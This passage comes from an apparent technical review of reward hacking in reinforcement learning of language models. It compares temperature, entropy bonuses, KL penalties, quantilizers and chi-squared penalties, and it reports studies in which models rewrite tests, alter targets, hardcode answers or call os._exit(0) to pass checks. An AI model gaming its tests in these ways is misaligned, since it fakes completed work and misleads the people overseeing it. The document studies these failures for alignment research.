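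Many trainers also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose p is 0.95 and a model gives an honest token 97% and the first token of an exploit 3%. At T = 1, the sampler keeps only the honest token, so the model never samples the exploit. At T = 1.2, the honest token falls to 94.8%, so the sampler keeps both tokens and picks the exploit's token 5.2% of the time.

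Once an exploit appears, GRPO reinforces it most strongly on problems that the model can't yet solve. The exploit's advantage is about 7.9 if it is the only passing attempt among 64, but 1 if half the attempts pass. Even without training, most models in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* cheated more as the games became harder and less when the exploit was harder to find or carry out.

Besides randomness, how common a rewarded feature is may affect whether a model discovers a loophole. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against a language-model judge and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words. A judge isn't an automatic check, but the bonus works like a known loophole. The model learned to exploit it in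 six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It never did so in the other two, and Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the rewarded features were too rare in those tasks.

In the six successful settings, exploitation began sooner when the feature appeared more often in good answers early in training. Where good answers were at least as likely as bad ones to have the feature, exploitation began at steps 68 and 116. Where their odds of having it were about half those of bad answers, it began at steps 460 and 478. One explanation is that training makes any habit that accompanies good answers more common, so the model can drift towards an exploit while learning the task. Six runs are too few to establish this, but if it is right, limiting random exploration would not prevent the model from discovering exploits this way.

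### A small share of cheating examples was enough

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a program can measure both the proxy and the true reward exactly. The model gets a list of numbers and a target, and has to reach the target by combining the numbers with arithmetic, using each once. The puzzle is in `solution.py` and the test is in `test.py`, and the model returns edited versions of both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle. An attempt counts as cheating if it passes the test without solving the original puzzle. The model can do this by changing the numbers or target, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes.

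Khalifa and colleagues trained eight open models on this task with GRPO, using eight attempts per puzzle. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles, although the same exploit was available throughout training.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models that had not cheated on 15,599 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Every solution passed its test, but about 1.2% did so by cheating, which o4-mini sometimes did when it couldn't find an answer. At first, the fine-tuned models still almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, the rate rose to between 80% and 90% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

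In a further run on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the cheating examples were removed before fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning was left unchanged. Cheating stayed near zero, and the true reward rose to about 0.78, the highest of any version tested. The loophole and the sampling settings were the same in both runs, so the difference came from what the model was likely to try at the start. If the model fine-tuned with the cheating examples had copied the 1.2% rate exactly, about 9% of its groups of eight attempts would have contained an exploit.

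More cheating examples generally led to earlier cheating. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating, and each model was slowest to start cheating with the 5% set. But fine-tuning can also make an exploit less likely. With no fine-tuning examples, Qwen2.5-3B reached a cheating rate of about 60% by changing the target, but after fine-tuning on the 5% set, its rate levelled off at about 19%. The honest 95% of the examples may have taught it enough arithmetic to solve more problems without changing the target.

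The same paper shows that a model can cheat less without doing the task better. A strict instruction not to alter the test brought the 7B model's cheating rate below 20%, but its true reward fell to zero. Subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model cheated also brought the rate below 20%, and the true reward kept improving.

### Temperature in a trained model

Khalifa and colleagues also measured cheating at two temperatures after training. At T = 0, the model always picks its most probable token.

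| Model | Training | Exploit | Cheating at T = 0 | Cheating at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Fine-tuning with 1.2% cheating examples, then reinforcement learning | Rewrites the test | 96.3% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning only | Changes the target | 60.7% | 60.0% |

Sampling at T = 1 reduced cheating by 11.3 percentage points in the 7B model and made almost no difference in the 3B model. The table doesn't show whether the 7B model solved those problems honestly instead or tried to cheat and failed. If a cheating response is 300 tokens long, a 0.04% chance per token of a mistake that ruins the cheat would be enough to explain the whole drop.

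Khalifa and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning concentrated the 7B model's probability on one cheating response, while reinforcement learning alone left the 3B model with more varied outputs. The figures seem to fit the opposite interpretation at least as well. A model that is 85% likely to cheat on every puzzle would cheat on all of them at T = 0, so a large gap between the two temperatures suggests that the model is uncertain whether to cheat. A model that cheats on 60% of puzzles at either temperature is probably almost certain to cheat on some puzzles and almost certain not to on the rest. The two models also differ in size, training and exploit, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference made one more sensitive to temperature.

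The 7B result provides even less evidence about the effect of entropy during training, because the temperature changed only after the models had learned to cheat. A higher training temperature could still increase cheating, reduce it or have no effect.

Temperatures well above 1 would probably reduce cheating simply because the model would struggle to complete most exploits, just as it would struggle to complete correct answers. In *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*, Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO and tested it at many temperatures. It solved 73.8% of the problems in MATH500 at a temperature of 1 and 0.4% at 1.5.

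### More attempts can bring cheating forward

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied when cheating takes over in 325 reinforcement learning runs on two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. In most runs, the prompt for a programming problem mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution but didn't show the function. The model could write its own version that accepted any solution. Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts are exploits.

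Increasing the number of attempts per problem from 16 to as many as 64 could make cheating start at an earlier training step. Deng and colleagues argue that this happens because more attempts make a rare exploit more likely to appear and be reinforced. This is plausible, but with 16 problems per step, going from 16 to 64 attempts per problem also raises the total attempts per step from 256 to 1,024. An earlier start in steps therefore doesn't necessarily mean that cheating took over after fewer total attempts. More attempts per problem also change the size and noise of each update.

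How often a model cheated before training didn't determine how soon cheating became frequent during training. Some models that cheated more at first took much longer to reach that point, while others that rarely cheated reached it quickly. In a second setup, where the prompt showed some of the tests, wrong solutions that happened to pass them were fairly common at first. Solutions that hardcoded the expected answers were much rarer but eventually dominated.

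The order of the problems also affected the onset of cheating, which came earlier when training started with easy problems than under many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that starting with easy problems leaves the hard ones until late in training, when few honest solutions compete with the exploit. This explanation agrees with the GRPO calculation above. They also built a simulator that tracks how likely the model is to solve, cheat on or fail each problem, and that learns from a few small runs how a result on one problem affects the others. Without any change to the randomness of sampling, four problem orders chosen with the simulator delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary ones. Accuracy without cheating before the onset was also slightly higher.

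Reducing the learning rate from 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ seems to have had an even larger effect. At the lower rate, the median onset was the same in every comparison of real and simulated runs. The most likely explanation is that these runs ended before half of the attempts were exploits, in which case Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset.

Runs with identical settings varied a lot. When Deng and colleagues used five real runs to predict the median onset of five others with the same settings, the average error was 23.5%, about twice the simulator's 11.3%. A difference between one run with an entropy bonus and one without could therefore easily be due to chance. Their data can't show whether sampling temperature changes how often models cheat, because every run used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95.

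### Training at a higher temperature

Experiments that do vary the training temperature mostly measure accuracy. Hou, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *T1*, combined several ways of encouraging exploration, including 64 attempts per problem, a temperature above 1 and an entropy bonus in the loss. They compared four temperatures on a 14-billion-parameter model:

| Training temperature | MATH500 | AIME, a harder competition |
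|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 78.2% | 19.1% |
| 1.1 | 84.6% | 29.0% |
| 1.2 | 86.4% | 29.3% |
| 1.3 | 84.6% | 24.3% |

Runs at a temperature of 1.0 or below often collapsed after a few steps. Hou and colleagues suggest that once a model starts to repeat itself or write nonsense at a low temperature, it rarely samples a sensible answer that could help it recover.

The researchers also needed safeguards in training, so they gave a reward of −1 to responses that were repetitive, too long or garbled. The model sometimes wrote fluent text that made little sense, and entropy rose sharply when it did, so they added a filter for improbable text. The accuracy gains therefore come from exploration combined with a corrected proxy reward. They are a reason to use a higher temperature, but they don't show whether a higher temperature makes a model more likely to find a flaw in its checker.

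Coding tasks are a better place to look for that effect, because test suites offer more loopholes than a comparison of final answers. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 for training an 8-billion-parameter model to write code. The lower temperatures kept entropy steadier but led to worse coding performance, while high temperatures risked an uncontrolled rise in entropy. The comparison covers only coding performance, so it doesn't show whether the model also found more exploits at 1.0.

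Exploration can also help a model stop using an exploit. *SAGE* (2025) describes a model that learns to rewrite search queries and gets stuck copying the original query. The training fix combines a penalty for copying the input exactly with a prompt that encourages new versions. The paper calls this forced exploration, but the penalty works by lowering the reward for one known exploit. An entropy bonus would reward any departure from copying, including a useless query.

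### Entropy can fall even when the reward is random

Some experiments give the model a reward unrelated to its answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives each response a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. No behaviour has a higher expected reward than any other, so there is no exploit to learn. Any systematic change in behaviour must therefore come from the training algorithm or the model.

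Cui and colleagues' approximation implies that entropy won't change on average when rewards are random, because a response's advantage is then unrelated to its probability. Chen and colleagues found that it does change, and they attribute the difference to clipping, which the approximation leaves out. In their analysis, clipping makes the policy more deterministic even though the rewards carry no information. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* tested its own predictions about clipping on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with random rewards and a 3-billion-parameter model with correct ones, averaging over three runs for each. In both models, the upper and lower clipping limits affected entropy in the predicted directions.

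Earlier work reported that random rewards greatly raised the MATH500 scores of Qwen-Math models, and other researchers suspected that these models had already seen the test problems. Chen and colleagues also found gains in Llama and QwQ models, so prior exposure can't be the whole explanation. They concluded that neither clipping nor lower entropy directly causes the gains, and that reducing entropy isn't enough to improve a model.

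Random rewards can raise test scores, so rising accuracy doesn't show that the reward was sound. A run with random rewards would be a useful control in a study of cheating because it would show how much of the change in entropy and exploit rate comes from the algorithm.

### Temperature as a rule for choosing among answers

Temperature can also control which of several finished answers a system returns. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, study a version of this process simple enough to solve mathematically. A predictor generates k numerical answers, a judge scores them, and the system picks one with probability proportional to exp(score/T). This is the Soft Best-of-n rule with T = 1/b, so at T = 0 the system always picks the highest-scoring answer. This T applies to complete answers and can differ from the temperature used to generate them.

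The judge's score for an answer y is −(y − y_R)², where y_R is the answer it prefers. Suppose the predictor's answers follow a bell curve centred on the truth, with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge prefers an answer that is d away from the truth. With a very large number of candidates, the selected answer has an average squared error of

1 − u + d²u², where u = 2/(T + 2).

As the judge gains influence, the remaining spread of the answers (the first two terms, 1 − u) shrinks, and the squared bias the judge introduces (the last term) grows. For comparison, a random choice has an error of 1.

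| Judge's error d | Best T | Error at best T | Error at T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 14 | 0.94 | 4 |

The best temperature rises with the judge's error, as Halder and Pehlevan found, but a high temperature can help only a little. When d = 2, always trusting the judge gives very bad results, and even the best temperature does only 6% better than ignoring the judge.

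In this example, the best temperature is above zero only when d exceeds about 0.71. The paper's approximate formula, which applies only at high temperatures, gives a positive best temperature even for a perfect judge. Halder and Pehlevan also found that extra candidates can be harmful when the judge is poor, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer that matches the judge's mistake.

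They tested the predictions on school mathematics problems, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write the answers and Mistral-7B-Instruct to judge them. Accuracy was highest at an intermediate temperature, and this best temperature was lower when a more detailed prompt made the judge more reliable. The results match the predictions only qualitatively, but they support the general pattern for judges that give graded scores.

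Pass-or-fail checks behave differently, because honest solutions and exploits get the same score. If 30% of the candidates solve a problem honestly, 10% exploit the test and 60% fail, the system returns an exploit 25% of the time at T = 0 and 10% of the time at a very high temperature. Honest solutions fall from 75% to 30%, so the system cheats less at the higher temperature only because it returns more failures.

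### Is a gap between training and test accuracy reward hacking?

Zhou and colleagues claim that a different kind of regularization reduces reward hacking. Their method, ERPO, drops the usual KL penalty on answers, which leaves the answers freer to change, and instead penalizes changes in the probability that the model assigns to the training questions. It also gives more weight to questions that were likely under the starting model.

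Zhou and colleagues conclude that ERPO halves reward hacking, their term for the gap between training and evaluation accuracy. The gap averaged 3.14 points for ERPO and 6.47 for ordinary GRPO. Both methods reached similar accuracy on the training problems, 77.1% for ERPO and 77.3% for GRPO.

The label doesn't fit well, because the gap doesn't compare proxy and true reward on the same attempt. The checker compares the model's final answer with the correct one, so a model that passes has normally answered the training question correctly. If it does worse on other questions, overfitting describes this better. A model could still exploit the checker by guessing or reaching the right answer through bad reasoning, but the gap doesn't measure either.

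The gap also existed before training, when the model had not yet received any reward to exploit. The starting model scored about 44% on the training problems and 31% on the evaluation, a difference of more than 13 points. The two measurements evidently differ in problem difficulty, sampling or some other respect.

Much of GRPO's later gap comes from its last checkpoint, where evaluation accuracy dropped suddenly. Training accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 76.7%, though Zhou and colleagues describe it as still high and call the pattern a classic sign of reward hacking. The evaluation score at that checkpoint was 58.4% or 66.2% depending on how the researchers split the same model across processors, which suggests an unstable model more than one that had learned to exploit the reward.

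ERPO may still be a better training method, since it improved accuracy on most of the tests. But its average policy entropy was lower than GRPO's, 0.42 compared with 0.51. Even if the gap did measure exploitation, the experiment would not support raising entropy to reduce exploitation.

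## How does raising entropy compare with staying close to a reference policy?

A KL penalty is larger for actions that the reference policy rarely takes, so it can discourage an exploit that an entropy bonus would not. This protection depends on the reference policy and fails in some cases, which several newer methods try to address. The experiments that test those methods on faulty rewards don't include an entropy bonus, so the comparison between KL penalties and entropy bonuses rests mostly on theory.

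### A KL penalty is an entropy bonus on a different reward

With a KL penalty towards π_ref, a policy P maximizes

Σ P(a) r(a) − β Σ P(a) log [P(a) / π_ref(a)].

Splitting the logarithm turns this into

Σ P(a) [r(a) + β log π_ref(a)] + β H(P).

The penalty is therefore an entropy bonus with α = β, applied to a changed reward. The added term, β log π_ref(a), is zero for an action that the reference always takes, and it falls without limit as the reference takes the action less often. Putting the changed reward into the formula for the Boltzmann policy gives the optimum:

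P(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

In the earlier set of 1,000 actions, one exploit scores 1.5, ten intended actions score 1 and 989 useless actions score 0. Suppose the reference policy takes intended actions 50% of the time, the exploit 0.01% of the time and useless actions the rest of the time.

| α or β | Exploit, entropy bonus | Intended, entropy bonus | Exploit, KL penalty | Intended, KL penalty |
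|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.95% | 0.05% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| 0.1 | 93.7% | 6.3% | 2.9% | 97.1% |
| 0.2 | 42.2% | 34.7% | 0.2% | 99.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 6.8% | 0.05% | 88.0% |

The policy takes an intended action 99.4% of the time with the best β, compared with 35% with the best α. In the odds formula, the ratio of the reference's probabilities (1 to 5,000) replaces the ratio of counts (1 to 10). The exponential factor is the same, so the exploit still becomes more likely than the intended actions once β falls below about 0.059.

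A reference policy that already uses the exploit can lead to more exploitation than a uniform one. If the reference takes the exploit 5% of the time instead of 0.01%, the optimal policy at β = 0.2 exploits 55% of the time, compared with 42% under the entropy bonus. Khalifa and colleagues' models started this way, because they had learned from data with about 1.2% cheating examples.

The KL penalty also discourages a legitimate solution as much as an exploit if the starting model is equally unlikely to produce both. Some developers have dropped the penalty when training with automatically checked rewards, so that models can move further from where they started.

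The reference policy matters most for text. In the earlier example with 10^500 possible responses, no entropy weight α made good answers the most common outcome. If the reference is a starting model that writes a good answer 30% of the time and the exploit once in a billion responses, good answers are the most common outcome for every KL weight β between 0.026 and 1.18. This fits Çağatan and Akgün's result at 2.8 billion parameters, where a KL penalty worked well and every entropy bonus failed.

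### Does the penalty do more than stop training early?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested this with a reward model of 6 billion parameters standing in for human judgement. Its scores were the true reward, and it also labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which they used to train smaller reward models as proxies. Writing d for the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, they found that the true reward in reinforcement learning followed

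true reward = d (a − b log d)

with a and b fitted to each setting. The curve rises, peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance from the starting policy but didn't raise the true reward. The penalty made the policy settle closer to the starting policy, much as stopping training early would. They warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

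A simple model of training shows why stopping early might be equivalent to using a KL penalty. Suppose each update multiplies an action's probability by exp(ηr(a)), where η is a small step size, and then rescales. After k updates from the reference, the policy is proportional to π_ref(a) exp(kηr(a)), which is the optimum under a KL penalty with coefficient β = 1/(kη). Training without a penalty passes through the same policies, so the protection comes from starting at a sensible model and not moving too far from it.

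With an entropy bonus, each update in the same model also raises the current probabilities to the power 1 − ηα, which gradually removes the influence of the reference policy, π_ref. After 1/(ηα) updates, the exponent on π_ref has fallen from 1 to about 0.37. Eventually that influence disappears, and the policy is the same as if training had started from random behaviour.

KL divergence from the reference policy is a poor measure for comparing optimization methods. Picking the best of 60,000 responses by proxy reward gives a divergence of only about 10 nats, while Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved the policy much further for a similar change in reward. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy reward. A policy can also move away from its reference without changing either the proxy or the true reward, and an entropy bonus encourages such movement.

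*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4 win rates as the true reward. DPO's loss comes from the KL-penalized objective, so including that penalty does not remove the peak.

### Rare, enormous errors can slip past a KL penalty

KL divergence averages the logarithm of each change in probability, so a policy can make a very rare response vastly more likely while adding little to the divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether this makes a KL penalty ineffective depends on how quickly high scores become rare under the reference policy. Let F(t) be the probability that the reference policy produces a response scoring above t. The distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if F(t) shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and light-tailed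 otherwise.

They proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policy has an average proxy reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. To build one, pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of responses above it to c/t. Those responses add roughly c or more to the average reward. The cost in KL divergence is about

(c/t) log [(c/t) / F(t)].

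When the reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence from that policy approaches zero as t rises. Suppose F(t) = 1/t³, c = 10 and t is a million. The new policy gives responses with rewards above t a probability of c/t, or one in 100,000. This adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003. If F(t) were e^(−t) instead, the divergence would be about 10.

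If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference must earn almost the same true reward as the reference, so nearly all the extra proxy reward is error. The policy isn't necessarily harmful, since it behaves like the reference on almost every attempt.

Light-tailed errors do less damage if they are independent of the true reward. Then exp(proxy/β) splits into one factor for the true reward and one for the error, so the true reward rises as much as it would without the error. If both follow standard normal distributions, each rises by 1/β, so half of the proxy's gain is true reward. Kwa and colleagues' proof of the general result assumes its conclusion in the last step, but the factorization proves the result whenever the tails are light enough for an optimum to exist at every β.

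Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward follows a standard bell curve and the proxy is exact, except for responses with a true reward between −1 and 1. There the proxy adds random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 2. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from these middling responses, so selecting for ever higher scores can't raise the average true reward beyond 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but a response near 1 needs less luck to pass a high threshold than a response near 0.)

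Current reward models may not have heavy tails. Scores from Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, looked close to a bell curve on 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat. Its scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The random strings are the relevant test for an entropy bonus, because its reference policy is uniform. Kwa and colleagues also searched for strings that Starling overrates. If a policy used the best such string in 1% of its responses, its KL divergence from the reference policy would increase by about 13, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

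The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed β would probably not end at one. The theorem also doesn't apply to bounded rewards such as pass or fail. With these rewards, an exploit like `os._exit(0)` can still score highest after the KL penalty is subtracted, but its penalty won't be close to zero.

### Capping how much likelier an action can become

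A quantilizer prevents this trick by limiting the ratio P(a)/π_ref(a) directly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces this method, which Jessica Taylor devised. It ranks actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top share q of the reference distribution. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference. For any harm c(a) that is never negative,

Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ π_ref(a) c(a)

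so a quantilizer that uses the top 10% does at most 10 times the expected harm of the reference. Taylor showed that it is also the best strategy among those with this kind of limit.

In the 1,000-action example, the exploit has a probability of 0.01% under the reference policy, and intended actions make up the rest of the top 10%. The quantilizer therefore exploits 0.1% of the time, and would still do so if the exploit scored 3 or 3,000. The KL-penalized policy, with the β that was best when the exploit scored 1.5, would exploit 98% of the time if the score rose to 3.

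A quantilizer depends on a good reference even more than a KL penalty does. With a uniform reference, the top 10% contains the exploit, the ten intended actions and 89 useless ones, so the quantilizer would choose a useless action 89% of the time. MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. Each use can make an action up to 10 times as likely as under the reference, and these factors multiply when an agent quantilizes at every step, so a sequence of 20 actions could become 10^20 times as likely.

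### Penalizing where a policy goes, not just how it acts

*Correlated Proxies* derives a penalty from the assumption that designers usually choose a proxy with some typical behaviour in mind, such as ordinary human driving, and that the proxy tracks the true reward under that behaviour. The paper formalizes this as a positive correlation ρ between the two rewards over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Elsewhere, the two rewards can differ by any amount.

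The penalty uses the chi-squared divergence between visit frequencies. If μ(s, a) is how often a policy is in state s and takes action a, then

χ² = Σ μ(s, a) [μ(s, a)/μ_ref(s, a) − 1].

Measure each reward's gain over the reference in standard deviations under the reference. The theorem says that, for any policy that visits only what the reference sometimes visits,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)].

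This is because the proxy can be split into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the visit frequencies can shift the remainder's average by at most √χ² times its standard deviation. If the proxy's average rises by more than this, the true reward must have risen too.

In the 1,000-action example, the correlation under the reference is 0.9996, because the reference almost never takes the exploit. A policy that always takes intended actions has a χ² of 1 and a guaranteed gain of 0.97 standard deviations, close to its actual gain of 1. A policy that always exploits has a χ² of 9,999. Its proxy gain is twice that of the first policy, but the bound allows a loss of 1 standard deviation, which equals its actual loss. The two policies differ much less in KL divergence, at 0.69 and 9.21.

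A χ² penalty helps more than an entropy bonus even when the reference policy is uninformative. With a uniform reference and the weight given by the theorem, the χ² penalty produces a policy that takes intended actions 81% of the time and exploits the misspecified reward 19% of the time. With an entropy bonus, the best policy takes intended actions 35% of the time and exploits the reward 44% of the time. But the theorem's weight depends on ρ, which a designer can't calculate without knowing something about the true reward.

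*Correlated Proxies* applies its penalty to visit frequencies because small changes in actions can lead to very different states. Suppose the reference policy chooses a high or low dose with equal probability at each of 1,000 steps. A policy that chooses the low dose 60% of the time has a KL divergence from the reference of only 0.02 per step. But its expected number of low doses is 600 instead of 500, more than six standard deviations above the reference's average. In the paper's simulation of insulin treatment, a policy with nearly the same doses as the reference led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

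The paper compared penalties in five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method.

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on visits | χ² on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
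| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as actions | 16.94 |

For a language model that writes a single response, penalizing departures from the reference policy's actions is equivalent to penalizing departures from the states it visits. In that setting, the results of KL and χ² penalties differ by less than the results of separate KL runs. In the pandemic and insulin settings, the KL penalty on actions prevented a disaster but did no better than the reference policy. The best penalty weights were chosen using the true reward, an option designers usually wouldn't have.

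The paper also proves that almost every penalty based only on action probabilities fails to guarantee an improvement in true reward over the reference policy. An entropy bonus has the same limitation, since it is a KL penalty on actions with a uniform reference. Soft actor-critic takes later states into account, but it favours states with many options, whether or not the reference policy visits them. Even if a guarantee existed for a uniform reference, it would only ensure a higher true reward than acting at random.

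The χ² method relies on a network, called a discriminator, to estimate how much more often the policy visits each state and action than the reference does. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that the original version updated this network too rarely, and trained policies still reached places that the reference never visited. Updating it more often greatly reduced the problem.

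Liu and colleagues also trained policies to do well under the worst-case true reward with a given correlation to the proxy. As expected from that objective, these policies beat the original method on worst-case reward. A more informative test used 1,000 possible true rewards sampled at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic settings. The new policies had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

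### Is flatness what entropy was supposed to provide?

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* subtracts γ‖∇J‖² from the objective J, where γ is a coefficient and ∇J is the gradient of J with respect to the policy's weights. This penalty is meant to steer training towards flat regions of J. The trainer estimates the penalty's effect on each update by calculating the gradient, moving the weights a tiny distance along it, and measuring how much the gradient changes.

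The argument assumes that similar responses have similar true rewards. If the proxy gives two similar responses very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. A policy on a sharp peak of the proxy produces many more such pairs than one on a flat region. The proof covers only continuous actions with Gaussian policies, so the evidence that the argument extends to text is experimental.

The table compares the method to a KL penalty on Qwen2.5 models. The figures for a learned reward are win rates, and the others are accuracy on school math problems.

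| Source of reward | Model | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Learned reward model | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Learned reward model | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Answer checker | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Answer checker | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
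| Language-model judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Exploitation was clearest with the judge. Without a penalty, the 0.5B model learned to exploit it with excessive brackets and invented tags. The KL penalty helped with the judge but lowered accuracy when an answer checker supplied the reward. The researchers stopped every run with a learned reward early, so the KL penalty's advantage in those runs suggests that it can do more than early stopping. However, they did not tune the KL weight for the mathematics tasks, so the results may understate what the penalty can do.

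Periodically resetting the reference policy also seems to lead the policy to flatter regions. Compared with a fixed reference, resets raised Pythia 1B's win rate on summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, but made almost no difference to Qwen2.5-1.5B. After several resets, the policy can be far from its original reference, so closeness to that reference can't explain the gain.

Some researchers have credited entropy with a similar effect. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, found that in some environments a more random policy makes the objective smoother and connects separate local optima. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO to control two chaotic systems with five entropy coefficients and ten runs for each. The bonus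 faded to zero over the first quarter of training, but policies with a moderate initial bonus were still more robust to noise later added to their observations. A larger bonus helped further on one system but hurt on the other.

Since the bonus had ended long before the tests, its benefit must have come from the policy it led training to reach. This fits the flatness argument better than the hedging argument. But the experiments tested noisy observations rather than wrong rewards, and their measure of flatness is hard to interpret. The measure is Fisher information, which shows how sensitive the action probabilities are to the policy's weights. For a Gaussian policy, doubling the standard deviation of the actions cuts this measure to a quarter even if the average action stays the same.

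Low entropy can also make a policy look flat, because Shen's bound on the gradient applies equally to a policy that has collapsed onto an exploit. An exploit such as `os._exit(0)` may even be flat in the intended sense, since small changes to the policy barely affect its reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says its method could favour flat but wrong regions, though it reports no such case.

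With continuous actions, randomness reduces the reward a policy gets from narrow exploits. Suppose an exploit earns 2, but only within a range of actions 0.02 wide, while the intended behaviour earns 1 across a range 0.5 wide. A policy that spreads its actions evenly over a width of 0.2 earns an average of 0.2 around the exploit and 1 around the intended behaviour. Choosing tokens more randomly doesn't average a language model's reward over similar responses in the same way, because changing one token can reverse the meaning of a response, and two responses with the same meaning may share hardly any tokens.
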